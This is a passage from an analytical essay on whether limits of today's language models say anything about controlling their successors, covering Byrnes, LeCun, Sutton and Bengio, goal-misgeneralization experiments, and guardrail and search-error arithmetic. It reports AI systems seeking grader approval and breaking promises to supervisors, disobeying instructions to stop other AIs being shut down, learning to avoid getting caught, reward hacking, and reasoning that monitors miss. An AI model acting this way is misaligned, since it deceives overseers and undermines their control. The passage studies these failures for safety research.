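He uses made-up numbers to illustrate where an LLM's abilities come from. Suppose someone asks a model for a difficult proof. Before training, the chance that its random output is the proof is 10^-50. The chance rises to 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after training on human preferences, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pre-training multiplied the chance by 10^47, or about 156 doublings, and all the later training multiplied it by 300, or about 8 more. Counted in doublings, 95% of the improvement came from pre-training, in which the model learns to continue what people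 have written.

Byrnes thinks today's LLMs are safer because they imitate people. People who write something kind are not usually planning to betray the reader, so a machine that imitates them usually isn't either. A brain-like AI would not copy people like this. In Byrnes's example, it sees a man queue for ice cream. It learns what he wants and that queuing is a way to get it, but it will join the queue only if it already wants ice cream. In the same way, it could learn everything about human kindness without wanting to be kind. Mitchell expects a machine that understands people to acquire some of their values. Byrnes disagrees, pointing out that hunters can understand animals and still kill them.

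A brain-like AI would get its desires from a reward function, the equivalent of the Judge in Byrnes's reply to Hawkins, and might satisfy it in ways its programmers did not intend. One game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The programmers could instead train a neural network to recognize behaviour that people approve of and use its output as the reward. But the network could score only what it detected, so an AI would get the same reward for avoiding harm as for doing harm without getting caught, and Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid getting caught.

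Supervision would be difficult too, because the AI would go on learning while it worked. If it had spent six months planning a new company, a weaker but trustworthy AI could not check one of its decisions without understanding everything it had learned, which would mean repeating most of the project. The supervisor might also pick up the ideas that had changed the other system's motives.

Byrnes does not think the problem is hopeless, because programmers will be able to choose the reward function. He estimates that the human genome makes people compassionate and inclined to follow norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. His argument gives good reasons to think that an AI which learned entirely from rewards would not be kind by default. But it depends on the successor learning that way, and neither Byrnes nor LeCun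 has a finished system on which to test their predictions.

### If Chollet is right about language models

In an online discussion, one participant argued that if Chollet is right about LLMs, work on AI safety is not overwhelmingly valuable. Byrnes replied that he agrees with Chollet and still thinks the work is overwhelmingly valuable. He compared the situation to a world that knows brilliant, ambitious aliens will almost certainly arrive one day, but not when they will come or whether they will care about people. Most people ignore this until a scientist announces that some dots in the sky are the alien ships. The dots turn out to be meteors, but the aliens are still almost certain to arrive, just as they were before the announcement.

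The participant answered that nobody has good evidence that the aliens exist, and that people who want to do good have more certain ways to do it. This argument about priorities is reasonable, and it would be strong if general AI were centuries away, but Byrnes noted that Chollet expected general AI between 2038 and 2048.

### Richard Sutton and the case against control

Byrnes fears a successor that learns from rewards, but Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, has spent his career trying to build one. Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs learn to mimic people and have no real goals, whereas an intelligent system would learn continually from the results of its actions.

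In the same interview, Sutton argued that digital or augmented intelligence will inevitably succeed humanity. He reasoned that humanity has no single authority that could choose a different course, that researchers will discover how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power and resources. He compared AI systems to children, whose parents try to give them good values without controlling their whole lives. He said people can choose to think of the machines as their offspring and take pride in them, or to be horrified.

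Sutton accepts something close to the ceiling claim and expects people to lose the kind of control that LeCun promises, though he does not predict a disaster. Someone could accept his first three steps without accepting his conclusion, since people might build systems more intelligent than themselves and keep power away from them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar. Sutton's doubts about LLMs do not help decide whether people would keep control, because both outcomes involve a machine that has overcome the limits of LLMs.

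### Yoshua Bengio's honest predictor

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton for their work on neural networks, agrees with LeCun that present training methods are unsafe and that a different design could be safe. But he does not make the ceiling claim. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI that only imitated people could still surpass them, because it could exchange information faster and run many copies of itself. In February 2026, Bengio also said that waiting for general intelligence was the wrong test, since an AI might be very weak at some tasks and already dangerous at others (Das, *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*).

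He believes that AI systems acquire unintended goals from both main stages of training. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, he gave the example of models that disobey instructions in order to stop people from shutting down other AI systems. He cannot see how this would earn a model rewards, but people might do the same for others like themselves, so he suspects that models learn it by imitation. Byrnes thinks imitation is the main reason LLMs are fairly safe. Both may be right, since human writing contains much loyalty and self-preservation as well as kindness.

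Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, has at its core a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. It would learn from much the same text as an LLM, but developers would first label almost all of that text as things people have said. They would label only a few statements as facts, such as proven theorems and direct measurements. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, an LLM might learn to write it too, whereas Scientist AI would look for the best explanation of why they wrote it.

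The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves once all the evidence has been taken into account. Suppose that 20% of new drugs work, and that a company announces success for 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that do not. The chance that a drug works, given that its maker says so, is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 28%

A model that imitated the company would repeat the claim that the drug works, whereas Bengio wants a model that would put the probability at 28%. Real questions have too many possible explanations to list, so a second network would suggest relevant ones, and the model would judge how likely each was and average over them.

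The training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. A forecast that a candidate will lose may discourage the candidate's supporters from voting and so cause the loss. If developers trained a system on what happened after people had read its forecasts, it could learn to make forecasts that influence events in ways that improve its score. Bengio would train the predictor only to explain a fixed collection of data, so that what people did with its answers would not affect its training.

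In the short term, the predictor could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how much harm a proposed action or answer might do. If *p* is the chance of harm when the system goes ahead and *q* is the chance when it does nothing, the guardrail blocks the action if

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a limit that people set in advance. If going ahead would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3. With α set at 1, the guardrail would block the action. The limit applies to the added risk, so the system would not have to refuse every request in a world that was already dangerous.

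The safety argument has become more precise since the first proposal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A harmful plan would get past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If the plan needed 20 such errors, and each had an independent one in ten chance of occurring by accident, all 20 would occur together once in 10^20 cases.

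That multiplication is valid only if the errors have no common cause. A hidden goal would be a common cause, because a predictor with the goal of making the plan succeed would make all 20 errors deliberately. The proof therefore depends on training not pushing the predictor towards such a goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that training on fixed data meets this condition, but they have specified what the data labelling must achieve without providing a finished method for it. The guarantee also does not cover misuse or honest mistakes. Even an honest predictor will overlook a hazard if the data contains no sign of it, just as LeCun's robot would overlook a harm that its world model failed to predict.

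The other difficulty is that companies want systems that act. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an honest predictor could become an agent if people asked it which action would probably achieve a goal safely. But a separate system that searched hard for actions the predictor rated highly might find ones it had rated wrongly, much as people find prompts that defeat an LLM's safety training. Bengio answers that the predictor would also estimate how reliable its own ratings were and reject questions on which they were unreliable. The 2026 proof covers the predictor but not an agent built from it.

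Bengio has explained in more detail than LeCun what would make his design, Scientist AI, safe. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that the work has made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He still considers the danger grave, because a safe design does not help if people build an unsafe one first. His non-profit, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by April 2026, but a model to rival those of the leading companies would cost billions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics expect Scientist AI to come too late to matter. Bengio considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, and he has come to think that a small group using AI to seize power may be more likely than an accidental loss of control.

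He was once much less concerned. He told Wiblin that around 2019 he had been "hiding behind the belief" that dangerous AI was so far off that people could enjoy the benefits well before it arrived. He had read about the risks for years, but he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT appeared, he could no longer believe dangerous AI was that far off.

### What surveys can and cannot show

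Marcus and Byrnes show that a person can consistently hold the ceiling claim without the control claim, but they don't show how many people do. Several surveys have asked related questions, but none of those described here asked the same people about both claims.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, so most held a version of the ceiling claim. Seventy percent opposed halting research on general AI until full safety and control mechanisms exist. People could oppose a halt without accepting the control claim, because they might expect control to be hard and see research as the way to achieve it.

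Concern about the risks is also common. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey by Katja Grace and others, published in 2024, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 14% would have doubted scaling and also seen a substantial risk of extinction, because 76% and 38% add up to 114%. Different people answered them, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the combination is not rare.

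Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts addressed the control claim more directly. It found that they tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which Byrnes's coffee-fetching robot illustrates. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some may have been confident without considering the main argument against their view, though their unfamiliarity with it does not show that they were wrong.

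In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute examined why 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics disagreed. The concerned group typically put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. When asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups gave estimates of about 40% and 30%. These sceptics' very low estimate for this century did not reflect confidence that people would always be able to control AI.

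## Whether reassurance from today's limits carries over to a successor

People who doubt LLMs often seem less worried about AI in general, understandably, since a machine that fails whenever it meets something unfamiliar is unlikely to take over the world. But LeCun, Chollet and Hawkins are each working on a replacement meant to cope with the unfamiliar. The following argument suggests that the reassurance does not apply to those replacements.

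1. Suppose that an LLM only interpolates, as Chollet has argued. In a situation unlike its training data, it will not competently pursue any goal, including a harmful one.
2. This makes the LLM less dangerous. It also means that the LLM is not general, because a general system has to cope with unfamiliar situations.
3. A successor that is general will cope with them.
4. The successor will therefore lack the incompetence that limited the danger from the LLM.
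5. So that incompetence is no evidence that the successor will be safe, and the control claim needs evidence of its own.

The argument only removes one reason for thinking the successor safe; it does not show that the successor would be dangerous. Someone could object to step 1 because a system can also do harm in familiar situations, but that would imply that LLMs are more dangerous without implying that the successor is any safer.

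A more promising objection is that a machine that generalizes well might do so in every respect. It would understand new situations and still pursue the aim its trainers intended, so the same improvement would make it both capable and safe. Several groups have tested this idea on small systems.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

The agent that ignored a coin and went to the coin's old position comes from an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward.

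During training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly instead, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the right-hand end.

The researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, which was getting the coin. But going right earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't favour either behaviour, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

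To find out what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there, but this agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet its critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. LeCun's design also includes a trainable critic.

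Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. To tell the two apart, they ask whether a goal or a fixed routine better explains the agent's path. In a simple grid world, they put the probability of goal-directed behaviour at 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and at about 7% for one that had memorized a route and got lost.

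An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as if it were the goal itself. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

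According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and an easier goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not afterward. The need for robust skills bears on the ceiling claim, because an agent that has only memorized its levels cannot do anything competently in a new one, including pursue the wrong goal. This kind of failure becomes possible only when skills generalize, which is what sceptics of LLMs want from a successor.

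The experiments also give some grounds for optimism. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But the researchers knew what to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves. People training a general system would have to work out which of its many possible goals their training had failed to distinguish. Some of the situations that would distinguish them, such as one in which nobody could stop the system, would be too dangerous to stage for real.

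Engineers may be able to predict some of these goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing unfamiliar pairs of objects. In about 90% of cases, a single score for each object, like a chess player's rating, correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. A simple mathematical model could predict an agent's preferences fairly well from its training history.

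This is encouraging for anyone who thinks of control as engineering, though engineers would need to know a great deal. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both groups used simple mazes, and a general system would have many more features than shape and colour to respond to.

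### The same problem in language models

All these agents were small networks that learned from rewards, so they are more like the successor Byrnes fears than like an LLM. Researchers later looked for the same problem in language models.

For an LLM in reinforcement learning, the obvious equivalent of the right-hand wall is the approval of the automatic grader that awards the points. Developers want the model to do a task honestly and well, and as long as the grader rewards that, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and further trained copies of each on invented documents. One set claimed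 that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
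| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was similar on average across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied. OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. But the experiment shows that varying the training tasks, the remedy for CoinRun, may not work here. A model that aims to please its grader will collect the coin wherever the trainers put it if it thinks it is being graded, so more varied tasks give training no reason to penalize it. Its behaviour might change only when it believes that nobody is grading.

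In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that would fail to generalize. They first taught a small LLM to answer sometimes as "Alice" and sometimes as "Bob". Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer the questions labelled B, but training had selected Alice, who refused them.

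They explain this with a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose that a model is a mixture of fixed ways of behaving, that it uses behaviour *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and that this behaviour earns an average reward of *r*ᵢ in training. Training adjusts the probabilities to increase

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

Training eventually eliminates every behaviour that earns less reward than the best one. What a behaviour does outside training is not counted, so it cannot affect which behaviours survive. The experiment proves only that such a failure is possible, since nobody trains a commercial model to be Alice or Bob. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similarly limited conclusion for agents in general, that if training cannot distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal in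 new situations.

A model can also go wrong because its makers reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), training agents to maximize the reward they could see widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of safety. A successor's makers would need to prevent goal misgeneralization as well, since it can occur even with a perfect reward, and the varied training used against it would not correct a bad one.

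Good aims sometimes carry over as well. OpenAI reports that models it trained to show beneficial traits also behaved better in seemingly unrelated situations, and were harder to push towards harm with hostile prompts or further training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training Claude models on cases resembling a safety test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and almost eliminated the model's own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the difference between models trained on "aligned" documents and those trained on "misaligned" ones disappeared as the tests became less like the training material.

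These results rule out the simple version of the optimistic objection, that aims generalize whenever skills do, but they don't support the opposite rule either. How far a system's aims carry over seems to depend on its training, and nobody has trained the successor yet.

### Taking comfort from well-behaved language models

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose draw reassurance from how AI is trained today in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", much of which Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They mainly compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents can only set an example, reward and punish, with no access to the child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. AI developers can inspect and change every weight in a network, control everything it sees, reset it, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Pope and Belrose also argue that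 if a model began to plot against its makers, training would tend to remove the plotting, because the network could use the same circuits to do its task better.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), he argues that developers could make LLMs a thousand times larger without any risk that one would destroy humanity of its own accord. He thinks LLMs are safe because they cannot secretly plan how to achieve goals in the world, as people can, and that this is also why they will never be general. He calls the limits on their danger and their ability "the same limit", so in his view researchers who removed one would also remove the other.

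He worries that optimists would not notice when their conclusion stopped applying. In his scenario, an optimist correctly concludes that LLMs are safe and keeps trying to improve them. The optimist then finds a design change that overcomes an important weakness. The new system still looks like an LLM with a small modification, so the old conclusion seems to apply, but the modification has removed the property that made LLMs safe.

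Ruthenis is right that evidence about LLMs transfers to general AI only if the two have something relevant in common. His stronger claim, that a general system would inevitably be capable of scheming, rests mainly on the example of human beings, the only general intelligences anyone had observed. Mitchell drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the same example, but a single example cannot establish either conclusion.

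Some readers objected that LLM-based agents might become very powerful while doing all their complicated planning in text that people could check. The o3 experiments give this hope limited support. The two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined wrote about the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39–42%, so someone reading their reasoning would probably have missed some cases. Another objection was that careful experiments on today's models can provide useful evidence about future ones, and Ruthenis conceded that his title might not have been the most accurate.

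He also predicted that LLMs would make no outstanding scientific discoveries, but Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He could answer that years of heavy reinforcement learning were the sort of modification he had in mind. The o3 versions became more inclined to please their grader during that kind of training. This fits his claim that ability and danger grow together, but it means that his assurance about LLMs no longer covers the systems companies are building.

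His argument creates a problem for anyone who holds the ceiling claim and is also reassured by the good behaviour of today's chatbots. If LLMs cannot become general, their behaviour is evidence about a different kind of machine from a general successor. It is reassuring about the successor only if there is an argument for what the two have in common and why that would make the successor behave well too. LeCun mostly avoids the problem, because he thinks LLMs are uncontrollable and doesn't cite their behaviour as reassurance. Pessimists need a similar argument. When Marcus calls the poor control of LLMs a dress rehearsal for general AI, he needs a reason to think that general AI would be poorly controlled too.

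Replying to Byrnes, Belrose denied that her case depends on general AI being anything like an LLM. She thinks it holds for a very wide range of systems, as long as developers align them by directly adjusting their internal connections. That could include LeCun's proposed successor to LLMs, since he intends to keep using neural networks.

Byrnes answers that a brain-like system would keep learning as it worked, so the results of an experiment on it would soon be out of date. He adds that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Belrose suggests letting the test copies keep learning too, in a range of environments. She also expects any instability in this learning to damage a system's abilities as well as its alignment, which would give developers a reason to fix it.

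Belrose's argument is the best available reason to think that reassurance might carry over, because access to a network's weights is a real advantage whether or not the network predicts text. But the researchers who trained the CoinRun agents could read and change every weight, and they controlled everything the agents saw. Training still left the wrong goal in place because pursuing it did not reduce the agents' reward. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* adds that having the weights does not mean understanding them, and that people may not survive a serious mistake to retrain the system and try again. Belrose's argument shows that developers would still have powerful tools for working on a successor, but they would also need to know what to look for and find it while they could still correct the system.

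### How the two claims affect the total risk

Some made-up numbers show how much a low estimate of risk can depend on the successor. Suppose that the first general AI might arrive this century through current methods (G1) or through a successor to them (G2), or might not arrive at all. Let L1 and L2 stand for people losing control of it in the first two cases. Then

risk = P(G1) × P(L1) + P(G2) × P(L2)

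where P(L1) is the chance of losing control if current methods get there first, and P(L2) is the chance if a successor does.

A sceptic might give current methods a 5% chance of reaching general AI first and a successor 70%, leaving a 25% chance that neither does. This sceptic distrusts LLMs, so they put the chance of losing control at 20% for a general AI built from LLMs, but only 1% for one built from the successor. The total risk is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 1.7%. The other rows of the table change one or both of the sceptic's assumptions.

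| Assumptions | P(G1) | P(L1) | P(G2) | P(L2) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the sceptic's claims | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| Successor as hard to control as LLMs | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 15% |
| Current methods much more likely to succeed | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 8.4% |
| Both changes | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 15% |

If the successor is as hard to control as a general LLM would be, the risk is 15% however likely the ceiling claim is to be true. The claim then affects only which machine people lose control of. It lowers the total risk only if the successor is easier to control, or if a ceiling makes general AI less likely to arrive during the century. For someone like Byrnes, who thinks the successor would be harder to control than an LLM, good evidence for a ceiling would raise the estimated risk.

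Complete certainty about the ceiling would not be enough to support the low estimate either. If current methods had no chance and a successor had a 75% chance, P(L2) would have to be below about 1.3% to keep the total under 1%. That is a very confident forecast about a machine nobody has built, and the sceptic would have to justify it with the control claim.

The formula is simplified: it treats current methods and successors as separate, though the first general AI might combine them, and it ignores differences in how bad a loss of control would be. Accounting for these complications would not make the ceiling claim a substitute for the control claim.

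### Does a ceiling buy time?

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the limits of current methods matter because they give people longer to prepare. Ruthenis considers a blunter version of this argument, that nobody needs to care about dangerous systems that current methods are not on track to produce. He replies that the leading companies are trying to build general AI, not just larger LLMs, and will change methods when they have to.

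The more careful version is a good argument. The risk in the second row of the table is 15%, and it would fall to 8% if a delay gave researchers time to halve the chance of losing control of the successor, from 20% to 10%. But the benefit comes from the research, and the ceiling only gives researchers time to do it. People who thought control would be easy anyway would have little reason to use that time. Byrnes complains in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that some researchers trying to replace LLMs already read Pope and Belrose's essay as confirmation that their own work is practically free of risk.

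The subject of the research also matters. Better filters for a chatbot's answers might be useless for a successor that works differently, while a better understanding of how goals generalize could help with both. Alexander's estimates suggest that the delay might not be long, and if Byrnes is right, the new method could go from its first impressive results to superintelligence within two years. In that case, the time before anyone discovers the method would be more useful for general preparation than for testing the actual system.

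### Is it too early to study control?

The other reply is that nobody can work out how to control a machine before there is a design for it. Engineers did not work out how to make jet engines reliable before anyone had invented one. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar reason for not planning around AI far beyond today's. Critics of the traditional arguments about AI risk add that those arguments concern imagined machines and may rest on mistaken ideas about how thinking and motivation work.

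This reply is partly right, since nobody can write safety tests for an unknown machine and some early worries about AI now look mistaken. But a sceptic who says it is too early to know whether people could control the successor can't also claim to know that control would be easy. That sceptic can criticize confident predictions of disaster, but can't put the chance of losing control at 1%.

The history of goal misgeneralization also suggests that early work can be useful. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related problems back to at least 2016. They credit Matthew Barnett with proposing their game with keys and chests in 2019, and Evan Hubinger with proposing, in 2020, a maze like one they used. People had described the failure, and ways to produce it, before anyone demonstrated it in a trained agent. They could do this without knowing the details of the agent because the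 problem comes from training that cannot distinguish two goals.

LeCun cannot easily say that it is too early to judge the safety of a successor to today's AI. He published a design for one in 2022 and says that systems built to it would be safe, so people can already ask whether his reasons are good.

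## Whether a successor can be safe by construction

LeCun expects an objective-driven system to be safe because the people who write its scoring rules decide what it does. His approach works if the rules capture what people want and the scores stay accurate while the system searches hard for high-scoring plans, but Byrnes doubts that either condition will hold.

### What goes into the cost module

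LeCun's 2022 paper puts the most important rules in the intrinsic cost, the hard-wired module that measures the system's discomfort. Byrnes's 2023 critique, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes everything specific that LeCun wrote about this module, a few paragraphs in all. In them, LeCun suggests drives that designers might include, but doesn't explain how to program them or why a system with them would be controllable.

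Byrnes first argues that three of the suggested drives, hunger, pain and curiosity, would give a system reasons to resist control. A system driven to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure it can recharge without anyone's permission. A system driven to avoid damage has a reason to make people unable to damage it. A curious system has a reason to get around anyone who might keep it from new experiences.

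Byrnes argues that leaving these drives out may not make a system safe, because it may need curiosity to learn at all, and because useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, raise the same problem of instrumental convergence. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, but he says that most people are also kind and follow norms, and that a machine will do neither for its own sake unless someone builds in the motivation.

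LeCun suggests some kinder drives, such as a lower cost when the system perceives joy in nearby humans. He doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes works out one way. Researchers record video from a robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, someone is praising the robot or anyone is in pain. They combine the ratings into one score, train a neural network to predict the score for any frame, then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

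A robot could earn an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, until they were delirious enough to thank it constantly. Byrnes guesses that something like this would be fairly likely, and he sees no strong reason to rule it out.

The underlying difficulty is that this design requires out-of-distribution generalization in two places. The frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic, the trainable part that predicts future costs, has to evaluate plans unlike anything the system has tried. Both will make mistakes, and the planner will favor plans that look good because of them. Byrnes imagines a system that discovers that films with certain strange textures get very high scores, makes more of them, and then has a reason to stop people from turning the films off. A system able to invent new technology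 would have so many possible actions that even a rare error by the critic might mislead it.

One reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract descriptions, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the frozen network's task easier. But people would then have to rate descriptions they might not be able to read, and the descriptions would change as the world model kept learning, while LeCun says the module that reads them must never change. The second problem seems serious, because the module may start to misread the descriptions as they change, and updating it would give up the protection LeCun wanted from keeping it fixed.

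Byrnes acknowledges that he is criticizing his own reconstruction, and LeCun may have something better in mind. LeCun's paper also presents a vision and leaves most of the design vague. Byrnes replies that this gap is different from the others. If someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and had only a few sentences on how to make it care about people, he would want all other work to stop until that was settled. He has not shown that a good cost module is impossible, and he thinks human kindness is decent evidence that one can exist. But LeCun claimed that the new systems would be safe by design, and this part of the design does not exist yet.

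### The robot and the child again

LeCun's guardrails could be much simpler than a score for human wellbeing. The coffee-fetching robot needs only a rule against hitting the child in the hallway. A very high task cost can outweigh a penalty for hitting the child, as in the earlier example, but so can an ordinary task cost, because planners weigh penalties by their probability.

Suppose that walking down the hallway has a task cost of 2 and a 10% chance of hitting the child, that the guardrail adds 100 for a collision, and that a detour through the garden has a task cost of 15 and harms nobody. The expected cost of the hallway is

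2 + 0.10 × 100 = 12

This is less than 15, so the robot takes the hallway and hits the child about one time in ten. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a limit on expected harm does not guarantee safety on any single occasion. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would raise the hallway's total to 102 and send the robot through the garden. Designers could also use a hard constraint that forbids any plan with more than a 1% predicted chance of a collision, however inconvenient the alternative.

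Both remedies use the robot's own estimate of the danger. In the table, the real chance of hurting the child in the hallway is always 10%, but the robot's estimate varies.

| Where the child is | Robot's estimate | Hallway cost, penalty of 100 | Hallway cost, penalty of 1,000 | Choice under the 1% constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 10% | 12 | 102 | Garden |
| Behind a sofa, about to run out | 0.2% | 2.2 | 4 | Hallway |
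| Under a blanket on the floor | 0.3% | 2.3 | 5 | Hallway |

The world model fails to predict the collision when the child is behind the sofa. When the child is under the blanket, it correctly predicts that the robot will step on the blanket, but the guardrail doesn't classify this as harm to a child. In both cases, the constraint fails in the same way as the larger penalty. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would catch both cases, but it might also make the robot of little use by keeping it out of every hallway where a child could conceivably be.

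### Why a wider search can be more dangerous

So far the robot has compared two routes. A capable planner compares many, and this matters because the errors in the plan it chooses are not a random sample of its errors.

Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and its predicted cost for each is off by an independent, random amount. The errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on zero, with about two thirds of them within 1 of zero. The planner will pick the plan whose cost it underestimates most. That underestimate averages about 2.5 for 100 plans and about 4.9 for a million. Searching more plans therefore lowers the predicted cost of the chosen plan without improving the plan.

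The same errors can let a harmful plan past a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail rejects any plan with a predicted harm score above 1, and some harmful shortcuts have a true score of 4. Each shortcut has about a 0.135% chance of getting through, because its predicted score must be at least 3 too low. If any shortcut gets through, the robot takes it, because shortcuts are quicker.

| Harmful shortcuts considered | Average size of the largest error | Chance that at least one gets through |
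|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | practically certain |

The guardrail is right about each shortcut more than 99.8% of the time. It would look excellent in a test on randomly chosen plans, but it becomes nearly useless against a planner that considers thousands of shortcuts.

A more accurate world model would make failure much less likely. If the errors were half as large, a shortcut would need an error six standard deviations below average to get through. The chance of that is about one in a billion, so even a million shortcuts would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a failure. Similar plans also tend to have similar errors, so a search through a million plans may involve fewer than a million independent chances of failure. But a neural network in an unfamiliar situation can be wrong by far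 more than a bell curve would suggest. The danger of search in practice depends on the errors that real systems make, which researchers have measured in two settings.

### Optimizing against a learned score

The first measurements came from language models. Companies often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train an LLM to get high scores from it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized answers to score highly on one of these, and then scored the results with the large model.

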